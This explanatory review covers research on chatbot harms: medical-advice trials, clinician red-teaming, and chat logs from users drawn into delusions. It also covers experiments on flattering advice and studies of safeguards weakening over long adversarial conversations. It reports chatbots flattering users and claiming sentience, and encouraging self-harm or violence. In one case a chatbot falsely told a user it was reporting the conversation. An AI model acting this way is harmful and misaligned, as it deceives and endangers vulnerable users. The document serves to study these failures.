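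A model can also fail to ask about a symptom that would change its advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, gives the messages of two participants who had the case of the student's headache and used GPT-4o. One reported a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended painkillers and rest in a dark room. The other described similar symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room.

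The first participant also knew that the headache had started suddenly but didn't mention it, and GPT-4o didn't ask how it began. The model also made poor use of the symptoms it was given. A stiff neck and sensitivity to light are warning signs when they accompany a bad headache, even one that didn't start suddenly.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) offers an explanation for the missing question. Language models first learn to predict the most probable continuation of a text, which teaches them to build on what is there but not to detect what is missing. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and further training might change this.

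### Where the right answers got lost

Incomplete messages like these were common. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, some because the model asked, and the other nine never did. With only 30 transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

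But the larger drop came after the model had suggested a relevant condition. Across the three models, when the models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. In conversations with participants, one came up about 69% of the time, a drop of about 26 percentage points. Only about 34% of participants' final answers included one, a further drop of about 35 points.

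Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another came closer to testing the model, holding back some information and using it to check the model's suggestions.

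After the trial, participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes. A developer that relied on their approval would have missed the failure, just as OpenAI missed the sycophancy in its update when it trusted users' ratings.

A small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in the style of patients. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. The laypeople were about 25 years old on average, so an older or sicker group might judge differently.

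### Why attackers and examiners miss the failure

A red-teamer judges an attack by what the model writes. The answer "indigestion" breaks no rule and is a reasonable reply to someone whose stomach hurts after a takeaway. It is a failure only because the patient has gallstones, which nobody could know from the transcript alone. A doctor could test the model by deliberately leaving out a crucial symptom, but would still not know how often patients leave it out or what they do after reading the reply.

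Exam questions have the opposite problem, because they include everything needed to answer them. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a US licensing exam. The question gives a woman's age, pulse, blood pressure, weight loss and the size of her thyroid gland, then lists four possible causes for her eye trouble. By contrast, a typical question from a patient is "How do I get rid of my headache?"

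In a real consultation, the doctor's questions turn the patient's story into something like the exam case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between the story and the case the "preformulation gap". It argues that developers who cite exam scores to support a medical chatbot are implicitly claiming an ability that the exam never tested.

Bean and colleagues tested whether exam scores could have predicted their results. They took 236 questions on the conditions in the trial from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, and compared each model's scores with those of the people using it. The model's exam score was higher in 56 of the 60 comparisons (three models, ten scenarios and two outcomes). In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

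Exam scores and users' scores were largely uncorrelated, so a developer could not have used the exam to predict which conditions users would score poorly on. If users had always scored 40 points below the model, a developer could have corrected for the gap by subtracting 40 from the exam score.

The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients. GPT-4o played someone with no medical knowledge, consulted each of the three models about each scenario and answered the same two questions. It named a relevant condition in 60.7% of the 300 conversations, far more often than real people did, and chose the right level of care in 57.3%.

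The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none. When simulated patients did ten percentage points better at this choice, real participants using the same model did only two to three points better. The simulated results did not predict at all how well real participants named conditions. The researchers tried only one simulator, built on a 2024 model, so a better one might match real participants more closely.

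### What clinicians found when they tested medical answers

Draelos and colleagues call their study red-teaming, although nobody in it tried to trick a chatbot. They collected 222 questions about general medicine, children's health and women's health, of the kind search engines suggest. Between September and December 2024 they typed these into the public versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama. Fifteen physicians then judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

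The physicians considered 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's problematic, with the other two models in between. They marked 5.0% of Claude's answers as unsafe, compared with 13.5% of GPT-4o's. Some answers contained factual errors that a worried parent would be unlikely to spot. Several recommended giving babies water, which can kill a young infant, and one from Gemini wrongly implied that milk from a breast infected with herpes was safe for a baby.

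The most common fault, however, was failing to ask for necessary information. Asked what to do about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o gave advice about pennies. The physician said it should first have checked that the object was a penny, because a button battery needs emergency removal. The physicians thus identified one of the Oxford trial's main problems by reading short questions and answers, but they could not tell whether a parent would have mentioned the battery if asked, or would have followed the advice.

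Draelos and colleagues estimate that chatbots could be giving over 2 million unsafe answers a month, because 43 million Americans ask them medical questions at least monthly and even the best chatbot gave unsafe answers 5% of the time. That estimate assumes real questions resemble the 222 in the study. Only one physician judged each answer, so the rates also depend on how strict individual physicians were.

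Clinicians who test chatbots for their own work find other faults. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour workshop in August 2024 for 46 people, 18 of them with clinical backgrounds. The organisers told participants to assume that users meant well and to try realistic clinical tasks. Participants found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers. One group gave GPT-4o the same X-ray twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and the model described a much straighter spine in the second. Another group asked Llama which of two patients should get a liver transplant. One patient's severity score was missing, and Llama assumed it was low and therefore put the other patient first.

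It takes medical training to see what is wrong with these answers, and an ordinary user would rarely ask such questions. But the organisers recorded only failures, so they could not estimate how common failures were. Many of the failures did not recur when the organisers repeated the prompts two to four months later, sometimes even on the same model.

New versions of a model can also introduce faults. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tested GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 on realistic cases, and reviewers judged 20.1% of the answers inappropriate. Of the answers that had been appropriate with GPT-3.5, 21.5% were inappropriate with the later models.

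The clinicians were much better than the trial participants at recognising dangerous advice. But the trial showed that people can receive a correct suggestion and still not use it, which the clinicians' tests could not detect.

### Objections to the Oxford trial

The participants were not ill and worked from made-up cases. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating AI at Stanford, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Real patients know where it hurts, can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, and have their health at stake, while the participants earned £2.25.

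Real illness could also make the conversations worse. Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist interviewed by VentureBeat, points out that someone in blinding pain would not write good prompts, and that patients leave things out because they are embarrassed or don't know what matters. Role-playing cannot easily explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, since both groups acted out the same illnesses, though it might if pretending to be ill makes symptoms harder to describe to a chatbot than to search for.

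Researchers who study people with real symptoms usually don't know the right answer. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* draws on 116,890 sessions from 2025 on Symptomate, a public website where people can describe their symptoms to a language model or fill in a fixed questionnaire. The records include the site's recommendation and what users said they would do next, but no doctor's diagnosis. Researchers can therefore tell whether people intended to follow the advice, but not whether it was right.

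The scoring may also have understated the participants' performance. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition matched, so longer lists had an advantage, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Some may have considered the right condition and not written it down. This objection does not apply to the choice of care, where participants had to pick one option and still did no better with a chatbot than without one.

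### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had retired the version of GPT-4o in the trial and that its newer models were significantly better at health questions. It also said that current ChatGPT models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That addresses one of the trial's main findings, but OpenAI's figure is only a ratio, so it could mean a rise from 2% of answers to 12%, or from 10% to 60%.

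The 2024 models already scored about 95% at naming conditions when tested without a user, so more medical knowledge alone would not have helped much. To do better with users, a newer model would have to get more information from them, or explain its suggestions so that they could tell which one to take seriously. Current models may well do both better, so the trial's percentages don't measure how often today's chatbots fail.

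Choosing the right level of care has been harder to improve. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, ten times each. The best model, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes research that included GPT-5 and found that almost all the models sent people to a doctor more often than necessary, and that only a few ever recommended self-treatment.

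In these tests, which involved no users, the models erred towards too much care, but the Oxford participants, including those who had consulted a chatbot, erred towards too little. A developer that had seen only the test results might have expected users to err towards too much care as well.

A trial described in a registry entry on Syfrah comes closer to repeating the Oxford experiment with a different model. Its organisers randomly assign laypeople to use either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, then compare their answers with their first guesses, made without help. This lets the organisers count how many people switch from a right answer to a wrong one after using the chatbot, which Bean and colleagues could not do.

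## Long emotional conversations: chat logs from people who were harmed

In the Oxford trial, a conversation about one illness could go wrong within a few messages. Other harms build up over weeks, as a user comes to believe that a chatbot is conscious or that they have made a great discovery together. Newspapers call this "AI psychosis". Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, consider the term too strong because most known cases involve delusions (beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence) without the hallucinations or disordered thinking of a psychotic illness.

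People with a delusion rarely report the chatbot as faulty, because its answers seem true to them. Much of the evidence therefore comes from conversation logs that users or their relatives handed over afterwards. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (March 2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues analyzed logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots.

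### The logs and the people who shared them

The researchers invited volunteers through a survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Other logs came from the Human Line Project, a nonprofit that runs a support community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred some participants after investigating the events in their logs, which the reporting corroborated. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were in formats they could not process, or showed no sign of delusion.

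The remaining logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One person's log made up 31% of the messages, and two people's logs together made up 48%. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was GPT-4o 81% of the time.

Nine participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient. One began by writing a screenplay with the chatbot and fell in love with a character it played. Another believed they had found a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

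### How the researchers labelled the messages

The team drew up 28 codes, which are labels with written definitions and examples, to describe what happened. One code is for a user expressing isolation, and another is for a chatbot implying it has feelings. The team, which included a psychiatrist and a psychologist, started with 53 codes, then cut and refined them over three rounds of labelling.

Checking every message against 28 codes by hand was impractical, so a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, did most of the labelling. It scored each message from 0 to 10 for each code, taking the three previous messages into account. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match, but the researchers required at least 9 for codes about harm and a few others.

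They then checked 560 of the labels by hand. Half were for messages the model had marked as matches, and half were for messages chosen at random. Three researchers judged each message without seeing the model's label, and their majority verdict agreed with the model 77.9% of the time.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. The model applied the code in question to 53% of the messages and the human majority applied it to 34%. Two raters who handed out labels at random at those rates would still agree about 49% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters actually filled:

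(0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

The exact figure is a kappa of 0.566, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers agreed with one another only slightly more, scoring 0.613 on a version of kappa for several raters.

Most of the model's mistakes were false matches. It missed 8 of the 191 matches that people found, but it added 116 that they rejected. Among the 280 random messages, the model found 49 matches and the human majority found 25. Percentages based on the model's labels may therefore be too high, in some cases by a factor of two, though accuracy varied a lot from code to code. Two researchers read every message that the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They kept 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked as violent.

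### What the chatbots wrote

More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy. The figure is above 70% when each participant counts equally, so that the heaviest users don't dominate. The category is broad enough to include restating what the user has just said, which any good listener does and the chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages. It also includes telling users that they or their ideas have grand significance, which the chatbots did in 37.5%. One chatbot told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

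The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of theirs, and did so at least once in 18 of the 19 logs. All the users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. They handled violent thoughts worse, discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraging it in 33.3%. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, but its chart, its introduction and Moore and colleagues' later summary all give a third. In one exchange, a user who believed that an AI company had killed their AI girlfriend threatened to kill the company's staff. The chatbot suggested trying to bring her back first and taking revenge afterwards.

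These last percentages are based on about 150 messages, and many of those can come from a single crisis. The study also has no comparison group. If GPT-4o was equally sycophantic with everyone, sycophancy alone cannot explain why these 19 people were harmed when most users were not, although it could still be dangerous for people who are already vulnerable. The researchers had no diagnoses, so they could not tell who had been ill before the conversations began.

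The study also cannot show how common such harm is, because the participants selected themselves, and people who still believe their delusions or are ashamed of them have little reason to volunteer. Estimating prevalence requires a sample of ordinary traffic, such as the one OpenAI used for its figures on psychosis and mania. But the logs show that chatbots wrote these things to real people in distress, which a red-teaming exercise cannot show.

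### Conversation length and declarations of love

Romantic messages and chatbots' claims of sentience were more common in long conversations. Moore and colleagues predicted how many more messages would follow each message, based on whether it carried a given code and how far through the conversation it came. They predicted the logarithm of that number, so each code's effect is a multiplier. Romantic interest from either side more than doubled the predicted number of remaining messages, and a chatbot's claim of sentience multiplied it by more than 1.5.

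The calculation would give much the same result even if declarations of love did not keep people talking. Because it adjusts for how far through the conversation a message comes, it mostly compares long conversations with short ones. A message halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50 messages after it, while one halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500, whatever either message says.

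Several explanations fit that comparison. A chatbot's affection may prolong conversations, or long conversations may allow time for affection to develop and safeguards to weaken. A lonely user may also want both affection and a long conversation. The best fix for a developer depends on the explanation. Changing how the chatbot talks about love would help most in the first case and shorter sessions would help most in the second, but neither may help the lonely user much.

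The order of messages provides a little evidence that chatbots follow the user's lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do so within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. However, the usual rates are based on all the logs, including long discussions of physics, so the chatbot's rates would be higher in a romantic conversation no matter who started the romance.

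A simulation can isolate one direction of cause, from the chatbot's sycophancy to the user's false beliefs. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as Bayes' theorem requires but don't suspect the chatbot of flattery. At each level of sycophancy, they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of something false. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, and the number rose with sycophancy.

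A made-up example shows how this can happen without any striking message. Suppose a user starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that their theory of physics is right, and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a right theory as with a wrong one. Each agreement then doubles the odds. After ten agreements they are 1,024 to 1,000, just better than even, and after 17 they are about 131 to 1, or more than 99%. But if the chatbot would have agreed with any theory, its agreement is not evidence, and the odds should still be 1 to 1,000. Real people also talk to friends and have doubts, so the simulation supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often it causes harm.

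### Warnings between 2020 and 2025

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users had been foreseen. In 2020 she tested how the company's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. At the time, an app called Replika used the technology to provide chatbot friends, and some users wrote on forums that they needed theirs to manage depression and anxiety. OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether to allow this use, and the two companies eventually stopped working together.

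In 2023 Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot made threatening comments, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. The episode started a discussion inside OpenAI about how such models might manipulate people.

In 2024, OpenAI gave outside red-teamers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. Although they knew they were testing a product, they thanked the chatbot more often than before and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The evidence of attachment was in the testers' own words, and a count of violations would have missed it because the model had broken no rule.

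The new voice prompted OpenAI to study its effect on users' emotional well-being for the first time. In autumn 2024 its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people recruited to use it daily for a month. Voice made no difference to their well-being. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes, though unhappy people may simply use it more.

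The safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI adopted the suggestion only months later, after reports of severe harm.

The findings about heavy users appeared online in March 2025, the same month that Altman and other leaders received the puzzling emails from users who felt uniquely understood. OpenAI then had both a research result and unprompted user reports that pointed to the same problem. It could not tell from either how many people were affected, and it released the sycophantic update a month later.

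That spring, ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. It also told him that it was reporting their conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published an analysis of Brooks's logs in October 2025. He applied classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had released earlier that year to 200 of ChatGPT's messages. The classifiers marked more than 85% as unwavering agreement and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. These figures describe one conversation, and Adler had no ordinary conversations to compare it with, but they suggest that OpenAI could have looked for such cases with tools it already had.

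Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him information about a method. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August, alleging that the company is responsible. The logs record what ChatGPT wrote, but we can't tell from them what would have happened without it.

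After the parents sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By November, the New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

### Why short adversarial tests miss this harm

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured how much the safeguards of three downloadable models weakened as conversations got longer. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for dangerous medical advice or information about weapons. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe. The share fell to between 38% and 61% after about ten messages, and to between 15% and 44% after about a hundred.

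The simulated users' messages became less openly harmful later on, but the answers kept getting worse, which suggests that the accumulated conversation matters as well as the latest request. A chatbot processes earlier messages each time it answers, so its past concessions become examples to follow. The original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words at once. GPT-4o could take in about 30 times as much, which made a long, consistent relationship possible. However, Salmani and Lewis simulated attackers and relied on one automated judge, so their percentages do not apply to lonely or deluded users.

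Testers also tend to start each conversation without any history. ChatGPT can retain details from earlier sessions, and some people in the log study found their own ways to keep a relationship going. One asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into new conversations. Researchers often prevent such carry-over so that each test is independent, which is sound practice for comparing models but removes part of what made these conversations dangerous.

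A user's state of mind affects both how a model replies and what the reply does to the user. A user who believes a chatbot's claim to be conscious may reorganise their life around it, while a red-teamer who elicits the same claim simply records it. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) ran 30 fictional users, based on real case reports, through 16-turn conversations with and without a delusion. The models detected distress about equally often in both versions, but directed users to help up to 4.5 times less often when a delusion was present. One small model responded properly when a user disclosed self-harm in plain terms, but treated self-harm as meaningful when the user gave it a spiritual purpose. A red team that tested only plain statements of distress would have missed this failure.

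A reviewer who judges replies one at a time may find nothing wrong with them. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a fictional man whose mildly odd experiences develop into psychotic ideas. Four of the models never treated his ideas as a possible sign of illness, and they offered him more emotional support as he got worse, although the human raters agreed poorly on how to score that support. Someone who had not read the other messages might rate a warm reply on day 25 above a dry one on day 5.

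Red-teamers could overcome most of these obstacles by holding longer conversations, keeping the chatbot's memory on and judging whole transcripts. Reproducing the user's belief would be harder. They would also need to count signs of attachment and growing conviction as findings, even when the chatbot had written nothing forbidden.

### Whether newer models do better

Several tests from 2026 compare GPT-4o with its successors in long or emotional conversations. Nicholls and colleagues tested five models using an invented conversation with a man who believes that reality is a simulation. They included none of the conversation, the first 50 turns, or all 116 turns before sending test messages, such as a plan to stop psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies.

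In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from the real chat logs of 18 harmed users. They had newer models write the chatbot's replies and another model judge those replies. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran scripted ten-turn conversations, partly to test users' complaints that GPT-4o's successors had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman, who work for a company, scored the replies with an automated tool.

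| Test | What it measured | GPT-4o | Newer OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholls and colleagues | Average risk, from 0 to 3 | 1.51 | 0.12 (GPT-5.2 Instant) |
| Sterna and colleagues | First day the model treated the ideas as possible illness | 22 | 7 (GPT-5.1 Instant) |
| *DelusionEval* | Replies with delusional content | 50.3% | 15.6% (GPT-5.4) |
| Keeman and Keeman | Crisis detection, out of 10 | 8.41 | 9.20 (GPT-5-mini) |

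The newer model did better in all four tests, despite their different methods. The results differ on the effect of conversation length. In the test by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all 116 turns, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the history grew. But in *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 produced more delusional content when it was given more of the conversation. Adding 350 earlier messages also raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

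The difference may arise because the invented conversation has clearer signs of illness than the real logs. By its end, the man thinks he can edit reality, which gives a model with good safeguards more to act on. The invented conversation was also only one story, and each model answered each test message once. It would be a mistake to assume that longer conversations always make a model worse, but a short test is a poor guide to long conversations either way.

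The invented conversation is evidence about GPT-5 because a researcher created it in September 2025 by playing the man in a chat with the ordinary version of ChatGPT. Over 116 turns, GPT-5 called itself "Anima" and claimed to be becoming conscious. In October, psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

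Most of these tests use an API, a connection for software developers, so the results may differ from what ChatGPT's users see. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns through both routes. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. Within ChatGPT, GPT-4o still behaved about three times as badly as GPT-5. When the researchers repeated a test on the same API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed, so even a careful result can go out of date without any announcement.

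Other companies' models vary widely in how often they confirm delusions. Aquilina and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% to 61% for four models with downloadable weights. Even within one company, newer or larger models are not always better. In *DelusionEval*, Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic feelings, close attachment or similar sentiments in 27.0% of replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

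A model that does better on one measure can also do worse on another. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at noticing a crisis but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. GPT-5.1 recognised the fictional man's illness in the 30-day test but never suggested that he take a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested a break on day 3, when he had described only mild odd experiences. A real person who was just tired and stressed might have found that alarming or stopped listening.

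None of these tests includes the GPT-6 models. The user's messages in every test came from a script, an old log or a language model, so the tests measure how chatbots reply and not whether fewer people come to harm.

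## Failures that users did not report: studies of everyday conversations

The 19 people in the chat-log study shared their conversations because they believed a chatbot had harmed them. Users who don't believe they were harmed don't report anything, and some click thumbs up. Researchers can search large samples of ordinary conversations for these unreported failures. Users' actions can reveal failures that don't show up in ratings, such as when someone sends a message the chatbot wrote and later returns to the chat to say they regret it.

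### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for ways the chatbot might disempower people by undermining their judgement. By their definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values.

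A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They distinguished three kinds:

- Reality distortion, such as confirming a user's belief in a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion, such as ruling on whether the user is a good person.
- Action distortion, such as making a user's personal decisions for them, down to the wording of a message to an ex-partner.

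Language models rated the conversations so that nobody had to read private chats. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first set aside conversations where these problems were unlikely, such as requests for computer code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of problem in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software grouped similar conversations and wrote a summary of each group for the researchers.

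Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

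More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would meet it unless the human rating was "severe". The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise. The rates also describe a conversation's potential effect on someone rather than its actual effect.

### How users rated these conversations

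Sharma and colleagues compared ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. A developer who looked only at the clicks would have counted these among Claude's better conversations.

In about 0.048% of the December conversations, or roughly 720, however, the user's messages suggested that they had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In another 0.018%, or roughly 270, the user appeared to have acted against their own values. Typically, they had sent a romantic interest or relative a message that Claude drafted, then returned to say things like "you made me do stupid things".

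Rated conversations with signs of such regretted actions scored below average. But those in which users had adopted a false belief scored above average, and most of these users expressed no regret. People may see nothing wrong with a false belief they hold, but can recognise a bad message they sent by the reply it gets.

The low scores for regretted actions are partly a result of the method. The software often identified these actions by the user's expressions of regret, and a user who has just blamed Claude for a break-up is unlikely to give a thumbs up. The study also compared different conversations, so it doesn't show that the same people changed their minds. Still, Anthropic could learn what had gone wrong from the users' own words, which it could not have done from ratings alone.

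Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Claude or its users may have changed, but a change in which conversations people rate could also explain some of the rise. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 400 are complaints about broken code. If a better model eliminates those complaints, the disempowering conversations rise from 5% to 8.3% of the total, even though there are still only 50 of them.

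### Experiments on flattering advice

Sharma and colleagues could not tell how the same users would have rated a less agreeable answer, because that takes an experiment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in all.

One study first tested how often chatbots take the user's side. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, and included only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 11 models from 2024 and 2025 took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

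In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes. They read either a sycophantic answer, which approved of what they had done, or one that agreed with the forum. In one of these experiments, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone, from warm to machine-like. In the other, they told some participants that a person had written the answer and others that an AI had. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to approve or disapprove.

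Participants answered most questions on a seven-point scale. The table shows how many points higher or lower the answers were when the advice was sycophantic.

| Measure | Tone experiment (804 people) | Source experiment (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
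| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic adviser more. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. A company that recorded only ratings and intended return visits would have preferred the version that led to fewer apologies. OpenAI had relied on similar measures in its A/B test of GPT-4o.

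Asking users whether the advice was fair would not have exposed the problem. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, reported that participants described the sycophantic model as objective or unbiased about as often as the disapproving one. People trusted an answer less when they were told an AI had written it than when they thought it came from a person, but it swayed their judgement just as much.

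The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they don't show how people would rate a balanced answer. This limitation matters most in the live chat, where the disapproving model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. A participant who had behaved well had good reason to rate that model poorly. The limitation matters less in the other two experiments, because forum users had already found fault with the behaviour. All three experiments measured what people said they would do after one session, not whether they came back.

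If people prefer such answers, training on their preferences could make models more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program trained to predict which answer is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, and the preference model picked the one it scored highest. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers taken at random, so the selection neither favored disempowering answers nor reliably filtered them out. Anthropic had trained the preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it didn't prefer disempowering answers the way users did.

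### A test built from real opening messages

Some behaviour that worries researchers is so friendly that few users would think to report it. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered an emotional message by presenting itself as the one person who understood the user's work. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a test for such behaviour from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Its users agreed to have their conversations collected anonymously in exchange for free access.

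Huang and colleagues first wrote a code of conduct, drawing on earlier research and advice from psychologists and specialists in online safety. Ten of its requirements apply to individual replies:

| Principle | What a chatbot should not do |
|---|---|
| Be open about not being human | Imitate human hesitation or very casual speech; include itself when it says "we" about humans; fail to correct a user who seems to take it for a person; suggest a new communication channel unasked |
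| Protect relationships between people | Invent a personal life; claim to have feelings; defer to wrong or doubtful claims; flatter; offer itself as a replacement for human company |
| Limit the effects of prolonged use | Use hooks to keep the user talking or bring them back |

An informed adult can override these defaults, for example by asking for role-play. A violation is a behaviour that earlier research links to risk, so it does not prove that anyone came to harm.

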